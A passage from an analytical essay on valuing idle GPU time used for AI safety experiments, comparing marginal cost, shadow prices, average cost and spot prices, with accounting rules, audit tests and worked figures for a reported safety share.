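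By November the value of the same GPUs was less certain. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), Anthropic's payments are due to rise to $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in the contract. But Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX has begun offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. Parekh compares this with a market price of $6.53. An experiment on one of those GPUs will cost about $5 an hour if SpaceX finds a tenant, but may cost little more than electricity if it doesn't.

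Smaller companies can rent out capacity too. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, based on conversations with brokers, that some AI startups appear to have committed to more servers than they needed.

These deals are for blocks of machines over weeks or years. No tenant would sign such a contract for six GPUs that are free between two and five in the morning, so $5.27 is far too high for a typical gap. The rental price matters more for surplus that lasts. If a company keeps 500 GPUs that it could rent out, the lost rent counts as a cost of the team that wanted them kept, as with headroom.

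### Average cost as a stand-in

Like Magee's model, Jerold Zimmerman's *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979) supports using average cost as a rough estimate of the shadow price. Its example is a leased long-distance telephone line. The company pays a fixed monthly fee, so one more call adds nothing to the bill. But as employees make more calls, their colleagues find the line busy, and that delay is a cost that doesn't appear on the bill. Charging each call a share of the fee discourages trivial calls, and the charge may be closer to the cost of the delay than zero is.

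Bruce Miller and A. G. Buckman studied Zimmerman's idea with a queueing model in *Cost Allocation and Opportunity Costs* (1987). How well the idea works for a GPU cluster depends on whether the company owns the right number of GPUs. In the example cluster, each GPU costs a fixed $1,200 a month and can deliver 600 hours. If the company owned the right number, the shadow prices over those hours would add up to $1,200 and average $2.00 an hour, which is the accountant's rate at practical capacity.

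If GPUs are scarce in only a quarter of the hours, though, the shadow price has to average $8 in those 150 hours and is zero in the other 450. Gap-filling jobs run mostly when GPUs aren't scarce. Suppose 10% of their GPU-hours fall in scarce hours and displace other jobs. Their shadow price then averages 80 cents per GPU-hour, and electricity brings their cost to 90 cents. At that rate, the month's experiments cost $540,000, compared with $60,000 at marginal cost and $1.26 million at average cost.

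Nobody buys exactly the right number of GPUs. A company that plans for tenfold growth and gets much more has too few, so its average shadow price rises above what the machines cost. If a startup rents too many servers, its average shadow price falls below what it pays for them. The accountant's rate stays the same in both cases, which makes it easy to audit but a poor guide to what the company gives up by using the machines.

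### Who decides what the waiting job was worth

Critics can object that nobody observes the shadow price, since accounts record what jobs cost but not what a job that never ran would have earned. An internal auction could provide some of this missing information. Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes one for a shared computer at Harvard, where users bid for time in an artificial currency and more important projects received more of the currency.

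In the two-hour example, suppose teams bid what each GPU-hour is worth to them. The highest losing bid in the afternoon is $3, which is the full price of a GPU-hour, including electricity. At night no bid loses, so the price falls to the running cost. To value the waiting jobs, the company needs only the opinions of the teams who want to run them.

Bids in an artificial currency show which of two jobs a team values more, but not how many dollars either is worth. To find a dollar value, the company would have to let teams exchange the currency for something with a price, such as rented GPUs or a larger staff budget. Bids also depend on how much currency each team has. Managers at OpenAI routinely refused the superalignment team's requests for more GPUs, and an auction would not have helped the team unless those managers had given it enough currency to bid with.

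The price also changes from hour to hour, which would make a published figure hard to follow, but this is mostly a record-keeping problem. Runway already divides the week into five windows for planning, and a developer could set one price for each window from the previous week's bids. It should then weight those prices by when the safety jobs ran, because a simple average over the month would overprice experiments run at night, when compute is less scarce than in the afternoon.

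A more serious weakness is that the shadow price depends on the developer's own judgment of what its experiments are worth. If managers decide that capability experiments are worth $20 per GPU-hour instead of $5, a safety evaluation that displaces one appears to cost four times as much, though neither the evaluation nor the machines have changed. A company could therefore report higher safety spending only because it had come to value capability experiments more.

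People outside the company may also disagree about what counts as a loss. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count a delay to a capability experiment as a gain. The shadow price measures the value the company itself places on what it gave up. That suits a reader who wants to know how much a developer is prepared to sacrifice for safety, but the loss to society could be quite different.

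Rental prices can limit how far managers stretch their valuations. If a company can rent a comparable GPU for $4 an hour, giving one up for an hour costs it about $4, even if the displaced experiment was worth $20, because it could have rented a replacement and run both. The rent it could charge a tenant for its own GPU sets a lower limit. Both limits are loose because moving a job to another supplier takes time and effort, and the upper limit disappears when suppliers have sold out.

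Market prices vary by source and listing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that transaction price for mid-October alongside a median advertised rate of $3.53. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median on-demand price of $3.92 for early November, but could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings. H200 listings on one day ranged from $2.09 to $13.78. An auditor could not use these prices to check a shadow price to the nearest dollar, but a developer that valued an H100-hour at $20 in November would have to explain why it had not rented more H100s.

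## The case for the market price of interruptible compute

Most of the rental prices quoted so far are for GPUs that a tenant can count on keeping. Interruptible GPUs, which cloud suppliers usually sell as "spot" or "preemptible", are much cheaper. Their price is the last candidate for valuing a gap-filling job.

Interruptible hardware is usually no worse than ordinary hardware. UpCloud's *Spot pricing for GPU Servers* (2026) describes the cloud company's interruptible servers as identical to its ordinary ones in specification and performance, except that UpCloud can reclaim them with 30 seconds' notice. Customers who accept the discount give up only the guarantee that they can keep the server. Average cost overvalues interruptible compute because it doesn't account for the missing guarantee, while marginal cost undervalues it, because customers pay well above the price of electricity for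 GPUs they may lose at any moment.

### What suppliers charge

Together AI, which rents GPUs to AI developers, began offering preemptible GPUs in September 2026. *Introducing preemptible compute* (2026) sets the price at a flat 50% of the on-demand rate. When Together AI reclaims a machine, customers get up to five minutes to save their work. They have no guaranteed minimum running time and may get fewer GPUs than they asked for when capacity is tight.

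Together AI also runs some of its own research on this spare capacity. It could sell that GPU time to customers instead, so half the on-demand rate is a plausible value for an hour its researchers use.

The largest cloud companies advertise bigger discounts. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business, offers up to 90% off, and Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* up to 91%. Those are maximums across many types of machine. For GPUs, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Best spot & community GPU prices* (2026), a comparison site's list, gave these hourly prices in June:

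| Supplier and GPU | On-demand | Interruptible | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, H100 | $6.88 | $3.37 | 51% |
| AWS, H200 | $7.91 | $2.38 | 70% |
| AWS, B200 | $14.24 | $2.69 | 81% |
| Google Cloud, H100 | $10.98 | $4.98 | 55% |
| Google Cloud, H200 | $10.85 | $5.35 | 51% |
| Nebius, H200 | $4.50 | $2.45 | 46% |
| Nebius, B200 | $7.15 | $3.95 | 45% |

Cloud prices change often, so these are already out of date, but discounts of about half were common.

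None of these prices follows scarcity from hour to hour. AWS adjusts its spot prices gradually, according to long-term trends in supply and demand. Google Cloud changes the price of a given resource at most once a day, and Together AI's discount is fixed. A developer that used such a price would charge the same at three in the morning as at the afternoon peak. But an auditor could look up the market price, unlike the shadow price.

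### Discounts at research centers

Universities and national computing centers also charge less for interruptible jobs, often by multiplying the hours a job uses by a charge factor.

NCAR's *Job submission queues and charges* is useful because it separates the discount for waiting from the discount for interruption. NCAR charges regular jobs at a factor of 1, lower-priority "economy" jobs at 0.7, and preemptible jobs, which run only on machines that would otherwise be idle, at 0.2. Users therefore get a 30% discount for agreeing to wait longer, and 80% if they also agree to interruption.

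The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois applies a charge factor of 0.5 to preemptible jobs on the A100 GPUs of its Delta cluster. According to NCSA's *Running Jobs*, each of these jobs is guaranteed ten minutes, plus up to five more to shut down. Jobs in the regular queue for the same GPUs also have to wait. ACCESS, a US program that gives researchers time on supercomputers, reported in October 2026 that their average wait over the previous month was 5.1 hours.

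Stanford University's *Apply for access to Marlowe* lists prices for the university's GPU cluster. From September 2026, an uninterrupted GPU-hour costs $0.30 and a preemptible one costs $0.25.

| Center | Regular GPU time | Interruptible GPU time | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| NERSC | 1 | 1 for two hours, then 0.25 | None, then 75% |
| NCSA | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Stanford University | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |

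Short preemptible test jobs at NERSC, which it can stop after five minutes, have a factor of 0.25 from the start.

The range from 17% to 80% is too wide to support any standard discount, and policy explains much of it. Stanford, for example, subsidizes its cluster and holds the rates below market value. According to Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge*, a preemptible hour cost $0.15 until the end of 2025 and then $0.20. The price rose again in September, for a total increase of two-thirds in eight months. The price of regular time rose by the same amount in September, so the gap between the two stayed at five cents.

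Until December 2019, NCSA took 25% off the charge for using its Blue Waters supercomputer for each of several kinds of flexibility, up to a combined 69%. HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, charges 6.00 yuan per GPU-hour at high priority and 2.40 at low priority, according to its *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase III)*. MIT CSAIL's *Shared Resources* describes research groups that pool their GPUs instead. A member of one group can use another's idle machines, but loses them immediately when the owner wants them back.

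### Alibaba's discounts and rebates

Alibaba's departments rent GPUs from the operator of the shared cluster, so the standby rebates and low-priority discounts that Li and colleagues describe amount to an internal market for interruptible time.

Suppose that in such a system a department pays $2.00 for a reserved GPU-hour and gets 80 cents back when it puts the GPU on standby, while the borrower pays $1.00. The operator keeps the other 20 cents to help cover electricity and the cost of evictions. By accepting these prices, the department shows that having the GPU ready in that hour was worth no more than 80 cents to it, and the borrower shows that its job was worth at least $1.00.

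This internal price is better evidence of what a particular idle hour is worth than any outside supplier's price, because it comes from the departments that could have used the GPU. A developer with a similar system could charge its safety team whatever other teams pay for low-priority time. But managers set both the discount and the rebate, and they may choose them to fill the cluster. If jobs are queuing at $1.00 an hour, the hour is worth more than that to someone.

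### What an interruption costs

An evicted job loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress. Alibaba's scheduler measures this loss as

*C* = *G* × (*t*<sub>now</sub> − *t*<sub>saved</sub>),

where *G* is the number of GPUs the job is using. A job on 64 GPUs that the scheduler stops 45 minutes after a save loses 64 × 0.75 = 48 GPU-hours. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, that is $72 of computing.

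The scheduler uses the formula to decide which jobs to stop. Suppose a reserved job needs eight GPUs. One server is running an eight-GPU experiment that last saved 30 minutes ago, so stopping it would waste 4 GPU-hours. Another server is running two four-GPU experiments that saved 10 and 20 minutes ago. Stopping both would waste only 2 GPU-hours, so the scheduler evicts those two. Li and colleagues compared the full scheduler with a simpler one that chose which jobs to evict at random and ignored past evictions, and found that low-priority tasks finished in 24% less time under the full version.

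A job's average loss depends on how often it saves. If it saves every *T* hours, evictions catch it halfway between saves on average, so each one wastes *T*/2 hours. If it also spends *R* hours reloading each time, and the scheduler evicts it once per *M* hours of running, the share of its time that it loses is about

(*T*/2 + *R*) / *M*.

If a job saves hourly, takes half an hour to reload and is evicted every ten hours, each eviction loses an average of half an hour of unsaved work plus half an hour of reloading. The job therefore loses (0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 10%, of its time. Saving more often reduces the amount of unsaved work lost, but each save also takes time.

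With enough warning before an interruption, a job can save its progress and lose almost nothing except the time it takes to reload. Together AI estimates that a full checkpoint of a model with 321 billion parameters takes between 22 seconds and four minutes to write, which fits into its five-minute warning. The same checkpoint might not fit into the two-minute warning described in AWS's user guide *Spot Instances*, and would fit into UpCloud's 30 seconds only near the fastest estimated speed. Two suppliers could therefore charge the same price for services of different value.

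The frequency of evictions varies even more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* reports an average interruption frequency that has historically been below 5%, but that covers all regions and machine types, most of which are not GPUs. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher rates on an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. The system evicted about half of low-priority tasks on average, with rates ranging from 2.31% at quiet times to as high as 93.53% in the late morning. A new scheduler later cut evictions by a third.

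On that cluster, an interruptible GPU was nearly as good as a reserved one at night but close to useless for a long job at 11 a.m. A flat discount averages over both, so safety experiments that run mainly at night would get better service than the discount implies. A developer could reasonably value that GPU time above the usual interruptible price.

Billing rules also determine who bears the cost of early evictions. Duan and colleagues explain that Alibaba could not charge for a low-priority task it evicted before the end of a guaranteed period, so Alibaba bore that cost, whereas a customer who pays by the minute bears it alone.

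### The price of a useful hour

If the interruptible price in the example cluster is $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 0.6 million GPU-hours of gap-filling experiments cost $0.9 million, compared with $60,000 at marginal cost and $1.26 million at average cost. The $1.50 price is half of $3.00, which is close to the $2.95 that EconoTimes reported as the late-November rent for an H100.

If interruptions waste 10% of the time, the experiments get 0.54 million useful GPU-hours, and each costs

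$0.9 million / 0.54 million = $1.67.

The $1.67 is the right figure for comparing the experiments with the same work on reserved machines. Multiplying it by all 0.6 million GPU-hours and reporting $1.0 million would be wrong, since buyers' expectation of interruptions already lowers the market price. The bill stays at $0.9 million, and the adjustment applies to the amount of research it bought.

Lost work accounts for only a small part of the discount. If it were the only drawback, an interruptible hour would do nine-tenths of the work of a reserved one and be worth $2.70. The other $1.20 must have another cause, such as uncertainty about when the job will finish or the supplier's lack of other customers for that hour. The uncertainty barely affects a team running a batch evaluation with no deadline, so interruptible time is a bargain for that team. It may be too expensive even at half price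 for a test that has to finish before a model's release.

The accounts can still add up. If the developer charges reserved jobs $2.10 an hour and gap-filling jobs $1.50, the charges cover $10.35 million of the $12.51 million it spent. It records the remaining $2.16 million as the cost of unused capacity, which is $0.36 million more than if it charged every job $2.10.

### List prices

The price a developer charges customers for using its models is a very different market price. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Such figures are easy to misread as "computing costs", which is how Fortune (2026) described an earlier figure of more than $600 a day by mid-August.

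The list price is what an outside customer would have paid for the same use. It includes whatever profit OpenAI makes and a contribution to costs such as developing the model, so it does not measure what the computing cost. It usually does not measure what OpenAI gave up either. If the researcher's agents ran on idle GPUs, no customer lost access to computing. The list price is close to the shadow price only when OpenAI is turning away customers who would have paid it.

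The difference could be very large for safety evaluations, which often consist of a model answering thousands of prompts. Suppose one GPU generates 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or 1.8 million an hour, and the list price is $10 per million tokens. An hour's output is then worth $18 at list price, 12 times the interruptible price of an hour on that GPU. At that rate, the example cluster's gap-filling experiments would cost $10.8 million, nearly as much as the whole cluster. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that values its other computing differently should not add in its staff's use of its models at list prices.

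### Whose surplus, whose profit

Spot prices also have problems, because a supplier's discount depends on how many idle GPUs it has. In the June list, AWS charged less for an interruptible B200 than for an interruptible H100, although the B200 is newer and costs twice as much on demand. An interruptible H200 cost $2.38 at AWS and $5.35 at Google Cloud. A developer could therefore value 0.6 million H200-hours at $1.4 million using AWS's price or $3.2 million using Google Cloud's, and neither figure would measure how scarce the developer's own GPUs were.

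Defenders can reply that the cheapest offer, here $2.38, still sets an upper limit, just as rental prices cap the shadow price. But many safety experiments use unreleased models, which a developer may not want to copy to another company's machines.

Outside prices also include the supplier's profit and the cost of finding and supporting customers. If those make up 30% of the $1.50, the supplier's own cost is $1.05. A developer that charged its safety team $1.50 would be reporting 45 cents of the supplier's profit and customer costs as safety spending. The full price is easier to justify if the developer could have sold the hour, as Together AI can. A company that has never rented out a GPU would first need to find customers, set up billing and keep their programs away from its models.

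Another difficulty is that a large developer's trades would change the market price. 833 GPUs running continuously would provide the example cluster's 0.6 million gap-filling hours a month, and a leading developer might need many times that. A developer that tried to buy interruptible time on that scale would push the price up or, in a shortage like the spring's, find none. Trying to sell that much would push the price down. Suppose the price starts at $1.50 per GPU-hour and falls by 10 cents for every 1,000 GPUs on offer. Selling time on 5,000 GPUs would then bring in $1.00 per GPU-hour, or $5,000 an hour, a third less than the $7,500 it would bring in at the original price.

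## Was the capacity really spare?

The four prices rest on different assumptions about what would have happened to a GPU if the safety experiment had not used it. Marginal cost assumes the GPU would have been idle, while the shadow price allows for another job that was waiting to use it. Average cost makes most sense if the company would eventually have owned fewer GPUs, and the interruptible price if it could have sold the time. A company can often check these assumptions against its own records.

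### Three tests

The *displacement test* is whether another job would have used the same GPU hour if the experiment had not. If so, the experiment's cost is the value of that job, or only the loss from the delay if the job ran later.

The *planning test* is whether managers bought or rented more GPUs because they expected such experiments to use them. If so, the experiments' cost should include the extra GPUs, even if the experiments run only in gaps between reserved jobs and stop whenever one arrives.

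The *disposal test* is whether the company could have rented the GPU out, returned it to a lessor or switched it off. If so, the price includes the rent it gave up (after selling costs), the lease payments it could have avoided or the electricity an idle machine draws. The electricity matters least, at only about 3 cents per GPU-hour.

If the answer to all three questions is no, an experiment costs only the electricity and other expenses of running it. The answers can easily differ because the questions cover different lengths of time. A job queue can be empty at 3 a.m. and full by 10 a.m., a lease may require months of notice, and a purchase plan covers years.

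If more than one answer is yes, adding the prices together overstates the loss. A GPU that could have run a $3 job or earned $1.50 in rent could not have done both in the same hour, so the company lost $3, not $4.50. Planning can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company bought 100 GPUs only because of its safety program, and capability jobs are now waiting for them. Without the program, the company would not have those GPUs and the capability jobs would still be waiting. The program should be charged for the GPUs, but not also for the delay to those jobs.

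### An evaluation in the nightly trough

Suppose a developer needs 2,000 GPUs for its chatbot during the day but only 1,400 at night. A safety team runs an evaluation on the other 600 from midnight to 6 a.m., using 3,600 GPU-hours. No other job is waiting, and the company would have bought the same number of GPUs without the evaluation. If it also can't sell six hours of GPU time, the evaluation costs $360 at 10 cents per GPU-hour.

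Disposal is the hardest of the three answers to be sure about here. Together AI sells interruptible time in short stretches, so a market for it exists. If the developer could sell these hours at $1.50 each and spent 20 cents per hour on finding and supporting customers, it would give up $1.30 for each GPU-hour it used itself. The same evaluation would then cost $4,680.

Many developers could not sell the time so easily. McNair and Vangermeersch describe a model that sorts idle capacity by whether a company could sell it. Capacity is *marketable* if a market for it exists, and *not marketable* if there is none or managers have decided to leave that market. It is *off limits* if the law, a contract or company policy keeps it out of use. A developer that refuses to run strangers' programs near its unreleased models has put its nighttime GPUs off limits to outside customers.

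The evaluation did not cost the company any rent if the company would have kept such a policy anyway. Managers could change the policy, which might be a reason to count the lost rent, but the policy protects the models whether or not the safety team runs anything at night.

### Safety and capability jobs in the same gaps

Suppose 800 GPUs are free for six hours one night, or 4,800 GPU-hours. Safety experiments use 3,000 of them and capability experiments use 1,800. In the morning, capability jobs that need 1,200 GPU-hours are still waiting. Those jobs would have run if the safety experiments had not, so 1,200 of the 3,000 GPU-hours used for safety, or 40%, displaced other work.

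If each displaced GPU-hour was worth $1.50, the night's safety experiments cost

1,200 × $1.50 + 1,800 × $0.10 = $1,980,

or 66 cents per GPU-hour. But if there is room for the waiting jobs the next night and the delay costs only 20 cents per GPU-hour, the total falls to $540, or 18 cents per GPU-hour.

This calculation assumes that the scheduler treats the two teams equally. If capability jobs had priority in the gaps, the safety team would have received only the 1,800 GPU-hours that nobody else wanted, and its experiments would have displaced other work only when they were slow to be evicted. Safety experiments at two companies with equally long queues can therefore displace very different amounts of work, depending on which jobs have priority.

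An empty queue can also be misleading evidence that capacity was spare. If managers let only the safety team use the gaps, no capability jobs will appear in the queue, because other teams cannot submit them. The displacement test then depends on what managers would have done with the gaps without the safety experiments. If they would have opened the gaps to every team, the experiments displaced the jobs that other teams would have submitted. The capacity was spare only if managers would have left the gaps empty.

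### A cluster bought larger to use the gaps

Suppose reserved jobs and headroom alone would have justified 9,000 GPUs in the example cluster, but managers bought 10,000 because they expected safety evaluations to keep the rest busy. Each GPU has a fixed cost of $1,200 a month, so the extra 1,000 cost $1.2 million a month. Running the experiments added $60,000, so their 0.6 million GPU-hours cost $1.26 million, the same as at the accountant's rate of $2.10 per GPU-hour.

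The planning test rarely gives such a clear answer. If the prospect of nightly evaluations persuaded managers to buy only 250 more GPUs, the experiments cost $300,000 for the machines and $60,000 to run, or 60 cents per GPU-hour. Managers may also have counted on other gap-filling work, such as generating training data. If safety work made up 40% of the gap-filling hours they expected, a simple rule would be to charge it 40% of the cost of the extra GPUs.

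In the hourly records, this case can look just like the nightly trough. The reserved jobs did not need the GPUs, nobody else was waiting, and the experiments stopped when asked. Only the purchase decision shows that the company would have owned fewer machines without the experiments. As with a shifting peak, work that began on spare capacity has become part of the reason to own the machines.

A researcher deciding whether to run one more evaluation should still use the 10-cent figure. But a company that reported the whole program at that price would leave out the $1.2 million a month it spent because of the program.

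### A safety team that gets only leftover time

Suppose a safety team asks for 64 linked GPUs for a month to train a model. At 600 usable hours each, that is 38,400 GPU-hours. Managers refuse because capability jobs on those GPUs are worth $3 per GPU-hour. Instead, they offer the team the same number of GPU-hours in the gaps between other jobs. The team cannot train its model in those gaps, so it runs small evaluations.

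| | Reserved request | Gap time the team received |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| Developer's cost per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $0.10 |
| Developer's total cost | $115,200 | $3,840 |

If the gaps pass all three tests, the developer gave up $3,840 for safety. Refusing the request saved the developer $111,360 compared with granting it, and did not make the gaps more expensive. But if the developer valued the gaps at the average cost of $2.10, it would report $80,640 of safety spending, or 70% of what granting the request would have cost.

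The harm to the research is a separate amount. If the team valued the training experiment at $200,000 and the evaluations at only $30,000, the refusal reduced the value of the research by $170,000. This loss may be the most important fact about the case, but it is not money the developer spent on safety. If the developer counted it as safety spending, the reported figure would rise every time managers refused a request.

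The company could report the harm in other units by publishing how many reserved GPU-hours its safety teams requested and received, how long their jobs waited, and which experiments they dropped or redesigned. These figures would have been useful in the dispute about OpenAI's superalignment team.

### Idle machines in US contracts and grants

Governments face a related problem when they reimburse contractors, because some of the costs are for idle machines. *Idle facilities and idle capacity costs*, a section of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), defines *idle facilities* as completely unused facilities that exceed the contractor's current needs, and *idle capacity* as the unused part of facilities that the contractor does use.

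The government pays for a contractor's idle facilities only if the contractor needs them because its workload fluctuates, or if it needed them when it acquired them and they became idle because of a change it could not reasonably have foreseen. In the second case, the government ordinarily pays for no more than a year, depending on how much effort the contractor makes to use, lease or dispose of the facilities.

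The rule is more generous about idle capacity, which it treats as a normal cost of doing business if two conditions are met. The capacity must be necessary or have been reasonable originally, and the contractor must have been unable to reduce it by subletting, renting or selling it while following sound business, economic or security practice. These conditions resemble the planning and disposal tests, and the mention of security would help a developer that keeps outsiders off its machines.

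To measure idle capacity, a contractor starts with what a facility could do if it ran for all of one shift, then subtracts normal interruptions, such as repairs, and actual use. A single shift makes little sense for GPUs, because it would give the example cluster a capacity of about 2.0 million GPU-hours when its jobs used 5.1 million. The rule allows a contractor to count several shifts where that is normal. If capacity is counted around the clock, the cluster's idle capacity is 6.0 − 5.1 = 0.9 million GPU-hours, the same as the accountant's unused practical capacity.

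The federal grant rule in eCFR's *General Provisions for Selected Items of Cost* is nearly identical, but it fits AI clusters more closely in two ways. It includes computing capacity "built to withstand major fluctuations in load" and gives consolidated data centers as an example. It also allows the cost of idle capacity only if the recipient could not have used that capacity on other federal awards, which is a limited version of the displacement test.

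The purchasing rules and the grant rules are both under revision. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025), part of an overhaul of the purchasing rules, keeps the conditions almost word for word. Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a broad rewrite of the grant rules, and Redstone GCI's *Proposed Rule Changes 2 CFR 200 Regulations Governing Grants* (2026) gives October 1, 2026 as the proposed start date for that rewrite. The grant wording described above is from August.

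These rules apply to safety reporting only by analogy. They determine whether the government will help pay for hours when nothing ran, and an hour used for a safety experiment is no longer idle. A developer that publishes its safety share also isn't asking for reimbursement.

They also give little support to a price of 10 cents. The cost of acceptable idle capacity goes into overhead, which is spread across all the contractor's work. Spreading the example cluster's fixed cost this way gives the $2.45 rate for every GPU-hour used, including those at night. A government can therefore agree that a company had good reasons to leave machines idle and still expect night work to be charged a full share of the cost.

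The distinction between idle facilities and idle capacity could create a perverse incentive. Suppose a contractor owns 1,000 surplus GPUs that nobody uses. If it runs a few small safety experiments on them, they are no longer completely unused, and the contractor could try to claim the rest of their cost as idle capacity. The FAR limits this because widespread idle capacity among similar machines may count as an idle facility.

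### Idle plant in the inventory standards

Accounting standards for inventory address a different problem, which is how much of a factory's fixed cost to include in the value of its goods. AASB's *Measurement of inventories*, the Australian version of the international standard IAS 2, requires companies to spread fixed production costs over normal capacity, the average output they expect. When output is low, the fixed cost per unit stays the same and the company records the remainder as an expense immediately. When output is unusually high, the fixed cost per unit must fall so that the goods are not valued above what they cost.

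The US standard, ASC 330, works in much the same way. FASB (2004), the board that sets American accounting standards, adopted wording similar to the international standard's. The change made clear that companies should expense abnormal idle costs immediately.

If the example cluster's GPU-hours were accounted for like goods in a warehouse, its $12 million fixed cost would be spread over its normal capacity of 4.8 million GPU-hours, at $2.50 each. In a bad month when jobs used only 3.6 million, they would be charged $9 million, and the other $3 million would be an immediate expense. In the example month, jobs used 5.1 million. Charging them $2.50 each would total $12.75 million, more than the fixed cost, so the rate has to fall to about $2.35. The jobs are then charged the entire fixed cost, and no expense is recorded for idle capacity, although 0.9 million usable GPU-hours went unused.

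The accounting standards separate out only abnormal idleness. According to the text of ASC 330 in KPMG's *Inventory* (2025), normal capacity is a range, and accountants must judge when production is abnormally low. The standard's examples of possible causes are a large drop in demand, shortages of labor or materials, and unplanned downtime. A nightly dip in computing use does not fit these examples, because it happens every day and is already included in the average.

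A safety experiment is not inventory, and companies normally record research as an expense when they do it. The inventory standards therefore do not apply to the experiments, but an accountant might borrow their reasoning. The two kinds of rules would treat the four cases as follows:

| Case | Contract and grant rules | Inventory standards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in the nightly trough | The company needs the GPUs by day, so their idle cost is acceptable overhead | The trough is normal, so the evaluation carries a full share of fixed cost |
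| Safety and capability jobs in the same gaps | The GPUs are busy, so there is no idle cost to dispute | Both kinds of job carry the same share |
| Cluster bought larger to use the gaps | Acceptable if the plan was reasonable; if the experiments never start, the extra GPUs may become idle facilities | The experiments count towards normal capacity and carry a full share; if they never start, some fixed cost becomes an immediate expense |
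| Safety team that gets only leftover time | Same as the nightly trough | Same as the nightly trough |

Neither kind of rule distinguishes a safety team that chose to work at night from one that had no alternative. The inventory standards would also assign the same rate to the experiments in all four cases, although their cost, as estimated by the tests, ranges from 10 cents to $2.10 per GPU-hour.

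### Records that could settle a case

A scheduler's queue log is the best evidence of displacement. It records which jobs were waiting, when they arrived and what hardware they needed. An auditor could use it to estimate what would have happened without the safety experiments:

1. Take the log for a period, such as a month, and remove the gap-filling safety jobs.
2. Run the scheduler's rules on the remaining jobs, with the priorities and hardware limits that applied at the time.
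3. Count the GPU-hours that other jobs gain.
4. Check which of those jobs really ran later, and treat them as delayed rather than lost.

Researchers already replay months of cluster records to test new schedulers, so such a replay is practical for a company that keeps good logs. The auditor would need the history of the priority settings as well as the current ones, because a company could put safety jobs ahead of capability jobs for most of the year and move them behind just before an audit.

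Eviction records provide a check on those settings because they show when a reserved job requested its GPUs and when it got them. If a job waited 15 minutes for 40 GPUs that safety experiments were holding, the experiments displaced 10 GPU-hours of other work, even though they officially had the lowest priority.

Logs can understate demand for idle capacity because they contain only the jobs that people submitted. Researchers who expect a long wait may not submit anything, and those without access to idle capacity can't submit jobs to it. A company could test for this hidden demand by opening its idle capacity to every team for a few weeks. Alibaba's experience with low-priority jobs suggests that the capacity would fill quickly.

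The planning test requires documents from before the purchase, such as usage forecasts and the memo that managers approved. McNair and Vangermeersch regard keeping standby capacity as a strategic decision, so senior managers probably have these documents, rather than the engineers who run the scheduler. An auditor could set the forecast for gap-filling jobs to zero and calculate how many fewer GPUs the same plan would have included.

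Managers who want safety work to look cheap have a reason to leave it out of capacity plans, so the auditor should also compare the plans with later GPU orders. If the company ordered more GPUs each time gap-filling jobs pushed up utilization, those jobs probably influenced the orders, even if the plans don't mention them.

Lease terms, offers from possible tenants and the company's security policies help show whether it could have returned, sold or rented out the capacity. *Idle Facilities and Idle Capacity*, a chapter of guidance for US defense auditors, lists signs that a contractor no longer needs a facility, such as when nobody can demonstrate a current need for it or the contractor has dropped it from the regular maintenance schedule. If servers in a cluster no longer receive software updates or hardware checks, that would similarly suggest the company could have returned or sold them.

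These records might not show that a safety team asked for reserved GPUs and didn't get them. If a manager refuses the request in a meeting, no job reaches the scheduler, and the log shows only small evaluations run at night, as if the team needed nothing more. To measure the harm to its research, a company would have to keep a separate list of requests, with the number of GPUs, the purpose and the answer.

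## How each price changes the reported safety share

Before it can publish a safety share, a developer that knows exactly what its gap-filling jobs cost still has to decide how to price the reserved hours that safety work used and what total to divide by.

In the example cluster, safety work used 0.15 million reserved GPU-hours and 0.6 million gap-filling ones. The first four versions of the safety share in the table price reserved safety work at $2.10 an hour, or $0.315 million in total, and use the month's total spending of $12.51 million as the denominator. They differ only in the price of a gap-filling hour. The $5.00 price is an assumed value for a GPU-hour when other jobs are waiting.

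| Method | Reserved hour | Gap-filling hour | Safety work | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling jobs at marginal cost | $2.10 | $0.10 | $0.375 million | $12.51 million | 3.0% |
| Gap-filling jobs at the interruptible price | $2.10 | $1.50 | $1.215 million | $12.51 million | 9.7% |
| All jobs at practical-capacity cost | $2.10 | $2.10 | $1.575 million | $12.51 million | 12.6% |
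| Gap-filling jobs at the scarce-hour price | $2.10 | $5.00 | $3.315 million | $12.51 million | 26.5% |
| Every hour at its own shadow price | $5.00 | $0.10 | $0.810 million | $22.56 million | 3.6% |

Depending on the price used, the reported safety share ranges from 3.0% to 26.5% for the same experiments on the same machines. The highest figure is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that every gap-filling hour displaced a valuable job in a month when 0.9 million usable GPU-hours went unused. Pricing each hour at its own shadow price instead assumes that GPUs were scarce whenever reserved jobs ran and free in the gaps. The resulting total of $22.56 million is the value of all the hours used, not an amount that would appear on a bill.

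These differences amount to a lot of money at a large developer. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One percentage point of that is almost $100 million. If a company of that size had the example cluster's mix of jobs, switching from marginal cost to practical-capacity cost would add roughly $900 million to its reported safety spending for the quarter, even if it did no additional research.

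### One price for every hour

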